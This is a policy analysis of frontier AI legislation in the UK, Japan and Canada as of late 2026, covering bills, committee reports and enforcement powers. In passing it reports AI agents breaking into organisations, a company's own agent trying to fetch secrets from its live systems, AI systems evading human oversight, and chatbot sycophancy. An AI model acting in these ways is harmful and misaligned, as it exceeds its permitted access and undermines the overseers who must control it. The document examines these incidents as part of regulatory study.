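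The government kept postponing the bill. Ministers were reluctant to move away from the Trump administration's position on AI, and by mid-2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Keir Starmer's government introduced neither version, so the plan for compulsory testing lapsed. In June 2026 a peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", which the peer attributed to a fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

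By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was less open to a new law at Labour's conference shortly afterwards. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could evade human control. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

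The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. A developer that uses other material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but has probably not committed a crime. British copyright law also does little to prevent training abroad. Getty Images, for example, dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it accepted there was no evidence the training took place in the UK.

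People in Britain can use a model trained in California, and criminals can use it against them, even if Narayan is right that nobody will soon build the most capable model in Britain. Parliament could write a law that covers foreign developers selling in Britain, as the EU AI Act does in Europe.

A better argument for waiting is that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose access to them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no frontier law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The AI Act might explain some of the extra four percentage points in the EU, but the EU also has stricter rules on competition and other matters. A British frontier law might delay a few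 releases, which would harm British companies if they need the latest models to find flaws in their own software. These figures don't suggest that most developers would leave.

### What the cybersecurity bill would do

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend regulations from 2018. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that those regulations already cover essential services such as energy, transport, water and health, and some digital services such as cloud computing. The bill would add large data centres and more IT providers, and would let regulators deal with critical suppliers to the services they oversee.

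The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons in November 2025 and at first did not want it to mention AI. When an MP proposed amendments on AI incidents in February 2026, the minister replied that singling out AI would give "undue priority" to one source of risk. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a record of that debate, he called the bill "technology-agnostic" and said the government dealt with AI risks "primarily at the point of use". Frontier regulation, by contrast, starts with the developer.

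Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes that the King's Speech of 13 May carried the unfinished bill over into the new session. By the time the House of Lords was examining it in the autumn, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and other organisations, and the government had changed its mind. On 12 October, the government announced that it would explore ways to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

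Nuala Polo, UK public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, criticised the government in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. She said it had promised only to consider, explore or look at these measures, with "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, which would be the victims of an incident, and not to the companies whose models caused it.

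In the announcement, the government partly defends itself by saying it wanted to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment proposing a power to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. But ministers would still have to consult the industry and make secondary legislation, the more detailed rules that a statute authorises. Polo's criticism about obligations on developers therefore still stands, at least until ministers write those rules.

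Commentators disagree about how far the new clause would reach. Smith thinks it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She argues that if an energy company used Model A, the bill could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the clause more narrowly, as letting the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write to her.

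Both could be right, since Smith mostly describes whom the government could investigate and Miller describes when it could start. Suppose an agent built on Model A shuts down a British water company's pumps. On Smith's reading, the government would have a binding power over a frontier developer, because it could question the developer in California as well as the water company, and perhaps require tests of the model.

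Even then, the clause would fail the target test. The government could act because Model A was running the water company's pumps, and it could do the same if the company had used a much smaller model. If Model A had broken into a film studio's computers, the bill would probably not apply, because making films isn't an essential service. The bill's long title, reproduced by UK Parliament, limits it to systems used "in connection with the carrying on of essential activities".

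The clause also may not meet the content test. A power to ask questions after an incident is weaker than a standing duty to report one, because the government has to hear about the incident first. Miller, HelmGuard's chief technology officer, describes a near miss in which one of the company's own agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems and the company's defences stopped it. Under the bill, reporting a near miss like this would be voluntary.

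Some peers wanted the bill to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments from Lionel Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI, and one from John Birt to create a single cyber regulator. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator. It also resisted an amendment from Tim Clement-Jones to let the state intervene when an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

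Statutory powers for AISI would have brought Britain closest to a frontier law. If AISI could demand Model A before release, the developer would have a binding duty to hand it over. That duty might not meet the content test, because it wouldn't require the developer to assess or limit the model's risks. An amendment that also made the developer fix the problems AISI found would clearly qualify. When describing the bill in late November, however, Miller mentioned only the power to gather information about incidents.

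By then MPs were debating the version that came back from the Lords. If the Commons accepts all the Lords' changes, only royal assent remains. If it rejects or alters any of them, the bill goes back and forth between the two houses until they agree. The bill does not seem to have received royal assent by 4 December, but it still could before the end of the year.

The bill will come into force in phases after royal assent, according to *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* by ADS, a British defence and security trade association. The AI measures also depend on consultation and secondary legislation, so they are very unlikely to bind anyone by 31 December.

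### The committee's proposal

*Guardrails for growth*, by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls on Parliament to regulate the developers themselves. The committee took evidence on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

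According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the former employees told the MPs about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons not to raise concerns, while the developers said they would not release unsafe models. But the developers use different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own models meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic may mean different things when they call a model safe, and no British official has the power to decide between their definitions.

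The committee published its report on 18 November and identified ten gaps in British law and practice. The EU has already at least partly filled several of them for frontier developers.

| Gap in the UK | Nearest EU rule for frontier developers |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | The AI Act covers systemic risks, but developers mostly decide what level is acceptable |
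| No statutory power to access models | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice normally use outside evaluators |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Developers must assess risks from development, but the Act may not cover a model they never sell |
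| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Signatories send the AI Office a report before release |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| No power to restrict or stop a model | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The most capable open models have the same duties as closed ones |
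| Inadequate liability and redress | Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees can report breaches to the Commission anonymously |

To close these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and reassess a system after a material change in its capabilities, safeguards or use.

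The committee also wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI. This goes further than the EU or California, where developers largely set their own limits. For example, ministers could decide that nobody may release a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a listed pathogen. If tests showed that Model A exceeded this limit, its developer couldn't rewrite its safety framework to allow the release. But ministers would have to set limits for risks that even specialists find hard to measure, and revise them as models and tests improved.

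Keeping AISI separate from the regulator makes sense because developers may share unreleased models and embarrassing test results more readily with scientists who can't punish them. But the regulator would then need its own experts who understood the tests well enough to challenge a large developer, and it would have to compete with AISI and the developers to hire them. If the regulator relied entirely on AISI's judgement, developers would soon treat AISI as part of the regulator.

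The power to pause training would be much harder to use than the power to prohibit deployment. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British regulator could order the California company not to sell Model A in London, and the company would probably comply if it wanted British customers. An order to stop a training run in Texas would be difficult to enforce, although the regulator could threaten to keep the finished model out of Britain. The regulator would have more power over Google DeepMind's work in London, where the company is based.

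Neither power would help much once a developer had published a model's weights, because people could keep copying and running them. The committee is particularly concerned about the growing number of open models from Chinese developers. Controls before release matter most for these models, but a British regulator has the least influence over a foreign company that gives its model away and earns nothing in Britain.

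A law like this would probably pass the main rule's tests of legal force and content, since the regulator could force any covered developer to assess risks and report incidents. Its result on the target test would depend on whether the bill defined a high-risk system by capability or by use.

The committee's report doesn't oblige the government to introduce the bill. The government normally has two months to respond to a select committee, so its reply should be due around 18 January 2027. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, states the same two-month deadline. That report is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress, and "an AI bill" promised by the government might likewise address those subjects rather than frontier AI.

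The current session of Parliament began in May 2026. Sessions usually last about a year, so the next one would probably begin in spring 2027, though the government decides when to end a session and the last one ran for nearly two years. The cybersecurity bill took more than a year after its introduction to reach its final stages. If the government introduced a frontier AI bill in May 2027 and it moved at the same speed, it would become law around mid-2028, and its duties might take effect even later.

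### Burnham's international plan

Burnham sounded much more worried about AI on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read from a letter in which AISI said AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was still highly uncertain about this. Burnham also said attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

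His main response was diplomatic. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Its four principles are that people should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

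No British law yet requires developers to take the steps proposed for them in the compact. At home, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee's creation places no new duties on developers, though the committee might eventually agree on a bill.

Britain has good reasons to seek an international agreement. It can't regulate American or Chinese laboratories very effectively on its own, and a shared rule would reduce the risk that developers release their models everywhere except Britain. But neither is a reason to delay mandatory incident reporting, which the EU and California already have. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs, asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months and warned that international negotiations must not delay safeguards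 at home.

The compact could not affect the 2026 count in any case. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, almost eleven months after the deadline. Like the G7, the G20 can't legislate. The National reported on 4 December that the government wanted to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which might be easier than getting the United States and China to agree.

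On the same day, King Charles launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies present. Under the principles, developers and the organisations that deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles create no legal duty, and The National notes that they aren't intended to shape future regulation.

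### What could be law by 31 December

Of these proposals, only the cybersecurity bill has a realistic chance of becoming law in 2026. If it received royal assent in December, the UK would count under a very loose reading that accepted any enacted law about AI incidents. The UK would not count under the main rule, even if the AI clause somehow came into force immediately, because whether the clause applies to a model depends on the model's use in essential services.

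Parliament can act much faster when the government wants it to. In April 2025 it took a single day to pass a law letting the government take control of British Steel's operations. Ministers can also make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if existing law isn't enough to deal with a serious emergency, though no government has used that power. After a catastrophic AI attack in December, the government might use one of these routes to make frontier developers report incidents immediately.

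But emergency measures would more likely deal with the damaged services than create general duties for developers. Burnham did not propose emergency legislation when he spoke to MPs days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The chance that the United Kingdom meets the main rule on 31 December is probably no more than about 0.5%.

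## How close is Japan to binding duties on advanced AI?

Japan has had a national AI law since 2025, but it contains no penalties, and the government can't force a company to answer its questions. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined an amendment that would make providers of highly capable AI services take safety measures and report serious harm. The government plans to submit the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, in 2027, so these duties will almost certainly not be in force by the end of 2026.

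### What the AI Promotion Act asks of companies

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of its 28 articles, as translated in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), set out duties for the government in areas such as research, a national AI plan and a strategic headquarters led by the prime minister. None of its four chapters is about penalties.

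Only one article of Japan's AI law, Article 7, in practice addresses companies, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers in *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with national and local government measures ("shall cooperate" in the official English *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*), but they face no penalty if they refuse. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the article also encourages companies to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries.

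Article 16 sets out the government's powers, which the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Officials gather information on how people develop and use AI, and analyse cases in which improper uses or methods have infringed people's rights or interests. They can then give guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Chambers interprets this as allowing officials to name a company publicly, which might embarrass it into cooperating but can't force it to hand over documents.

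In December 2025 the government adopted guidelines under Article 13. The English version (Japanese Cabinet Office, 2026) contains advice for citizens as well as companies. In August 2026 a government panel broadly approved a separate code on intellectual property. This code isn't binding, despite the Jiji Press headline *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*, because companies can either comply or publicly explain why they won't.

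The Act therefore does not meet this question's requirements that regulation be binding and target frontier AI. It gives no authority the means to enforce the duty to cooperate, and that duty applies to a shop using a chatbot as well as to the developer of a frontier model.

### Why Japan left out penalties

Japan first considered a stricter law. In May 2024, the government AI strategy team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について（概要）* suggested examining whether developers of high-impact, high-risk AI needed legislation on top of voluntary guidance. It also raised the possibility of a public-private body to run the rules, because the technology changes quickly.

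An expert panel took a more cautious position that December. It wanted legal rules only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). But it did want a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information, which led to Article 7. The bill the cabinet approved in February 2025 left out penalties so as not to hinder innovation, Jiji Press reported in *悪質事業者、国が調査・公表*.

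The government worried more that Japan would use too little AI than too much. The Cabinet Office summary *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) justifies the Act partly by saying that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the technology. CoinGeek's *Japan bids for 'most AI-friendly country' title under new bill* cites Stanford figures showing that Japan attracted less than $6 billion of AI investment over a decade, while the United States and China together attracted more than $590 billion. It also reports that regulators feared OpenAI and Google might leave if the law was too strict.

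Voluntary rules had a better chance of working in Japan than in many countries. Japanese agencies have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, according to a review by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama that KeAi summarises in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. Companies also care about their reputation and work closely with ministries, so guidelines can constrain them without legal force. Guidelines probably work less well on a developer in California, because it depends much less on the goodwill of Japanese ministries.

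Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare but severe events. If nine of ten companies making capable models follow the guidelines, the tenth could still release a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

### Evidence that the approach was failing

The government's own panel acknowledged in the November outline that some providers had not cooperated with the government's inquiries, according to Infobae, which relies on a description of the document by the site Startup Fortune. Providers can currently choose whether to answer such inquiries.

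This shows that the duty to cooperate has not always worked, but it doesn't show that anyone concealed a severe risk. The unanswered questions might have been about copyright. In April 2026, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a proposal asking the government to consider penalties for providers that ignored requests to report. Its main concerns were deepfakes and AI images resembling anime characters (Asia Today, *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토*). The politicians noted that the EU can punish companies for withholding information and worried that Japan would find it harder to get answers. That seems likely, since a company with limited staff has good reason to reply first to the regulator that can fine it.

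Concern about more severe risks grew the same month, after Anthropic gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working code to exploit them. Asia Today's *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상* calls the model the direct trigger for a change in Japanese policy. In July, the cabinet adopted a new AI plan that, according to One Asia Lawyers, committed the government to continuously reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related rules.

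A working group under the government's AI strategy panel began the legal review on 28 October. Its members were unsure how much Article 16 could do. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that one participant said voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not in others. Another asked whether officials could demand reports when harm was only likely, because Article 16 refers to infringements that have already happened. Industry-specific laws don't fill this gap, since they mostly cover the use of AI and leave model development and testing unregulated.

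### What the November outline would require

The working group first settled on a narrow scope for regulation. At its meeting on 11 November, officials divided AI by whether it exceeded a certain level of capability, and divided risks into a specified group and all others. They saw a strong need for binding rules only where AI above that level created one of the specified risks. Existing laws and voluntary guidelines would cover everything else.

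The outline of 27 November keeps this narrow scope. According to Infobae, it would cover services that are highly capable and have enough users in Japan to pose a risk to society. Foreign services would be covered if they had intended users in Japan or another link to the country. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) suggests that the panel had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

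The panel has not set the capability threshold or the number of users. Training compute is one possible measure of capability, and the working group's papers compared the EU's compute threshold with the higher one in American states. Model B would exceed the EU's threshold but not the American one. A participant at the group's first meeting said that the compute needed for a given capability will fall, so Japan should also measure what models can do.

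Covered providers would have to stop their services from giving answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. Government guidelines would contain the technical details, so officials could update them as models improved. Infobae also cites a Seoul Economic Daily report that providers would have to check the identity or other characteristics of people using AI that is very good at hacking.

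Blocking dangerous answers would not stop a model from attacking somebody without being asked. ITHome's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), relaying a Kyodo News report, says the amendment is also meant to deal with AI that departs from its expected behaviour and gets out of control. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports that providers would have to tell the government about incidents caused by a malfunctioning system.

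Providers would have to notify the government when they detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it. This duty could be broader than California's in some cases. If somebody stole a model's weights, its developer might have to tell the Japanese government before anyone was hurt, whereas California's SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only after a death or injury. The panel has not chosen a deadline, but the outline refers to California's 15 days and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

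The government would enforce the safety duties in stages, first recommending that a provider correct a problem. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a good reason, the government could order it to act. The government could penalise a provider only for breaching such an order or for failing to answer a request for information. The working group had already limited penalties to these two situations in a draft of 18 November, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026).

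The size of the fines and the power to inspect companies are less certain than the rest of the proposal. The outline sets no amount for fines and proposes using other Japanese digital laws as a guide, though the business newspaper Nikkei reported that fines could reach ¥100 million (about $627,000). Nikkei also reported that officials might inspect the premises of companies with weak safeguards, but the panel proposes only to consider whether the government needs that power. If it does, the law would limit the power and protect trade secrets. Japan's AI Safety Institute might carry out the technical investigations.

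A law based on this outline would probably satisfy every part of the main rule except timing. It would apply throughout Japan, cover services chosen partly by capability, and require providers to limit severe risks and report serious incidents. It would also be enforceable without a provider's consent, though providers could be penalized for weak safeguards only after an order.

### A provider that does not answer

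Suppose Japanese officials suspect that criminals used Model A to find a flaw in a power company's software. They ask the model's developer in California for its test results and an explanation of its safeguards, but they get no reply. The table assumes that Model A is capable enough, and popular enough in Japan, for the amended law to cover it.

| What happens | Under the current Act | Under the outline |
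|---|---|---|
| The company ignores the request | Officials can ask again, give advice or name the company | The government can penalise the company for not answering |
| Officials learn from another source that the safeguards are weak | Officials can advise the company to improve them | The government can recommend specific improvements |
| The company rejects the advice or recommendation without a good reason | The government has no further power under the Act | The government can order the company to make the improvements |
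| The company disobeys the order | The Act provides for no such order | The government can penalise the company |

The power to penalise companies for not answering requests for information may prove the most important change, because officials can't recommend improvements to a model if they don't know how its developer tested it. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office who deals with AI, said the proposals were meant to ensure the government could get enough information when it was necessary or urgent (VOV).

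A fine might not be enough to make the company answer, though. If the company has annual revenue of $2 billion, it takes in ¥100 million in less than three hours. A company that had skipped important tests might rather pay than admit it, particularly if the admission could help people suing it elsewhere. The effect would depend largely on whether the government could fine the company again for each new request, which the press reports on the outline leave unclear.

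### Why the law will not be ready in 2026

The government plans to consult the public on the draft and submit a bill in the Diet's ordinary session in 2027. It also has to agree on the details with the ruling coalition parties, according to VOV. The bill has the support of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who told an international conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules.

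The original Act took full effect eight months after an expert panel's draft report, which is a rough guide to how long the amendment could take.

| Stage | AI Promotion Act | Amendment, as of 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's draft | 26 December 2024 | 27 November 2026 |
| Public consultation | 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 | Planned |
| Cabinet approval and submission to the Diet | 28 February 2025 | Planned for the 2027 ordinary session |
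| Passage | 28 May 2025 | Not before 2027 on the government's plan |
| Commencement | Partly on 4 June 2025, fully on 1 September 2025 | After passage |

The earlier consultation lasted about four weeks and drew 4,557 comments, according to the panel secretariat's results, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). A consultation of the same length starting on 4 December 2026 would take up the rest of the year, before the cabinet had approved a bill or the Diet had started to debate one.

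The ordinary session begins in January, and in 2026 it was due to open on the 23rd (The Japan News, *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations*, 2026). The same article described a planned government bill on personal data, which the cabinet did not submit until 7 April (Jiji Press, *悪質業者に「課徴金」導入*). The AI amendment could take about as long, because officials still have to decide which services it covers and how large the penalties should be.

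If the amendment instead followed the calendar of the original Act, the Diet would pass it in late May 2027 and its last provisions would take effect that September. That would be fast for a law with penalties, and early 2028 seems at least as plausible. Most of the 2025 Act set out duties for ministers, so companies had little to prepare. Under the amendment, companies would need to find out whether they were covered, read the government's guidelines and perhaps change their models' safeguards before the duties began.

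If a disaster made the law urgent, the cabinet could call an extraordinary session and the Diet could pass a short bill within days. But nothing suggests the government intends to do so, and the duties would also have to take effect immediately. The chance that Japan meets the main rule on 31 December is about 0.1%.

### Would the amendment drive companies away?

The fear of losing investment, which kept penalties out of the 2025 Act, could still weaken the amendment. Japan is a smaller market than the United States or the EU, so a developer might not think the Japanese market is worth the trouble of complying with another set of rules. Japanese companies would then lose access to the best models.

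But a developer that already blocks help with biological weapons for its European and American customers would not need to do much more for Japan, and the proposed rules would not affect most AI companies. Japan also attracted only a small share of AI investment while it had no binding AI rules, so a lack of regulation was not enough to bring investors in. New rules could still do harm, but this suggests that regulation is a minor part of the problem.

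Regulation might even help with one of the other causes. According to KeAi, Wang and Yokoyama found that Japanese people's reluctance about AI was mainly a matter of trust. A company might use a model more readily if it knew the government could make the developer fix a dangerous fault.

A more serious worry is that Japan might not be able to enforce the law abroad. Some participants in the working group said domestic companies would then carry most of the burden. A foreign competitor with no office or bank account in Japan could ignore an order from the Japanese government more easily than a Japanese developer such as Sakana AI.

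An order would be easier to enforce against the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have Japanese subsidiaries, which took part in the working group's hearing on 11 November, as did Google. All three have staff and customers in Japan and would find it awkward to defy the government openly. Enforcement would be harder against DeepSeek or Alibaba, the Chinese developers that the Seoul Economic Daily also mentioned as possible targets. It would be hardest for an open model whose developer nobody can identify, a case the working group raised at its first meeting. The outline concerns providers of services, so the government might have to deal with whoever offers the model to Japanese users.

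Companies may also hold back from building useful products if they can't tell whether the law covers them. They could tell more easily with a fixed compute threshold than with one based on capability, and Japan could combine the two, as the EU does.

Other participants thought the government might need stronger powers than the outline gives it. They suggested considering emergency orders and direct penalties, which would punish a provider for the breach itself. Under the outline, if Model A gave someone instructions for making a pathogen because its developer had never tested for that, the developer would first get a recommendation and could avoid any penalty by fixing the model. That is reasonable for most mistakes, but the damage from this one might be irreversible.

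## How close is Canada to a frontier AI law?

Canada was probably closer to a frontier AI law in late 2023 than on 4 December 2026. A bill with duties for general-purpose AI died in January 2025, and the government has not replaced it. The main AI safety bill now before Parliament, C-34, concerns the harm popular chatbots might do to their users. It is still in committee in the House of Commons.

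### The bill that died

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risk that "high-impact" AI systems would harm people or produce biased results. Companies would also have had to tell a minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

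The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In November 2023, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact system, such as those used in recruitment and healthcare. The amendments also added separate duties for general-purpose systems, meaning those designed for use in many fields, including ones the developer had not foreseen. Before releasing such a system, the developer would have had to assess the harm it could do, take measures to reduce the risks and test whether those measures worked. After release, the developer would have had to report serious harm.

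These duties had no compute threshold, so they would have covered Model A, Model B and many smaller models. They would probably have met this question's main rule, because they depended on how broadly capable a system was and not on a particular use. But AIDA defined harm mainly as injury or loss to individuals, so a developer might have argued that it did not have to look for wider risks, such as a model escaping human control.

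Parliament never voted on the amendments. The committee examining the larger bill spent much of 2024 on its privacy provisions and had not reached AIDA when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025. At his request, the Governor General ended the parliamentary session that day, which killed every unfinished bill.

AIDA had few enthusiastic defenders by then. Civil society groups objected that the government had drafted it without public consultation and put the ministry that promotes the AI industry in charge of enforcement, and companies found it vague. Mark Carney's government, which won the April 2025 election, did not revive it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. The federal budget of 5 November 2026 did not propose a successor to AIDA either, according to the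 law firm Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026).

### A voluntary code and an institute without powers

While Parliament was considering AIDA, the government published a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI. Companies that signed it in September 2023 promised, among other things, to assess foreseeable harms and test how well their systems resist attack. The first signatories included Cohere, a developer in Toronto, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The code was meant to apply until AIDA took effect, and it is still in place almost two years after AIDA lapsed.

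The government founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to research the risks of advanced AI. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that Solomon said the government had invested another $50 million in the institute, whose work covers model testing, evaluations, releases and incident reporting. Like Britain's AISI, the institute relies on developers' cooperation, because no statute requires them to share models with it or report incidents to it.

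### What Bill C-34 would require

On 10 June 2026, culture minister Marc Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers AI services as well as social media. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system on a public website or app that holds human-like conversations, gives answers that are not fully scripted, and is "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would seem to qualify, even though their developers do not sell them mainly as companions.

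The duties would apply to chatbots with more users than a number set by the cabinet. The cabinet could also designate a smaller chatbot that posed a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada. The company operating a regulated chatbot would have a "duty to act responsibly", which includes several more specific duties:

- It must take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content, such as material that incites violence or encourages a child to self-harm.
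- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
- It must reduce the risk that the chatbot will pose as a human or a licensed professional, manipulate users into emotional attachment, or encourage suicide or violence.
- It must let users report failures easily and give them a person to contact.

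The operator must also submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish most of it. The plan must assess the risks of harmful content and behaviour, describe the operator's measures against them and explain how well those measures work.

The bill is weaker on reporting. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" tell the federal police about a user who might kill or seriously injure someone. The guidelines would not create a duty to report, but within three years the minister would have to begin reviewing whether to create one.

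The Commission would have substantial powers over the companies it did cover. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and order an operator to comply, and the Federal Court could enforce its orders. Inspectors could enter premises with a warrant, or search a computer system remotely. The maximum penalty for a violation would be $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. An operator that disobeyed an order could instead face prosecution and a fine of up to $20 million or 5% of revenue.

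In September, Solomon promised a regulator that could hold technology companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). A single penalty of 3% of annual revenue would reach $1 billion only for a company with more than $33 billion in revenue. For Model A's developer, it would be about $60 million, the same as under the EU AI Act.

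### Frontier law or consumer protection?

C-34 would be legally binding, since the Commission could penalise companies even if they had made no voluntary commitments. Whether it would count as frontier AI regulation is more debatable, because its duties would apply to several frontier developers but are not about frontier models.

The bill could count as frontier AI regulation because frontier developers make most of the popular chatbots and would have to comply. The best way to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide may be to change how the developer trains the underlying model, in which case the bill would affect development as well as the finished product.

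Some of its definitions also cover severe risks. "Terrorism or violent extremism content" includes giving a person skills or expertise so that they can commit an act of terrorism. If Model A's chatbot taught an extremist to make a pathogen for an attack, its developer could face a penalty for inadequate safeguards. The safety plan must summarise any research the operator has done on chatbot content that poses a risk of significant physical harm. This research could include tests of whether Model A helps with biological weapons. The Commission could also add types of harmful behaviour by regulation, perhaps including breaking into computer systems.

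People who work on AI safety gave the bill some support. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, said its effectiveness depends heavily on how the government works out the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, also welcomed the bill but wanted Ottawa to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

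The argument against counting the bill is that it selects services by popularity. It would cover a companion app running on a small, old model if the app had enough users, but might not cover a far more capable model. Its duties also fall on the chatbot's operator, who may not be the model's developer.

| How a company uses an AI model | Would C-34 apply? |
|---|---|
| A start-up runs a companion app with millions of users on a small open model | Yes, if it has enough users |
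| Model A's developer offers it to the public as a popular chatbot | Yes |
| The developer sells access to Model A only to other businesses | Probably not to the developer, though a customer's popular chatbot could be covered |
| The developer uses Model A only in-house, to design its successor | No |
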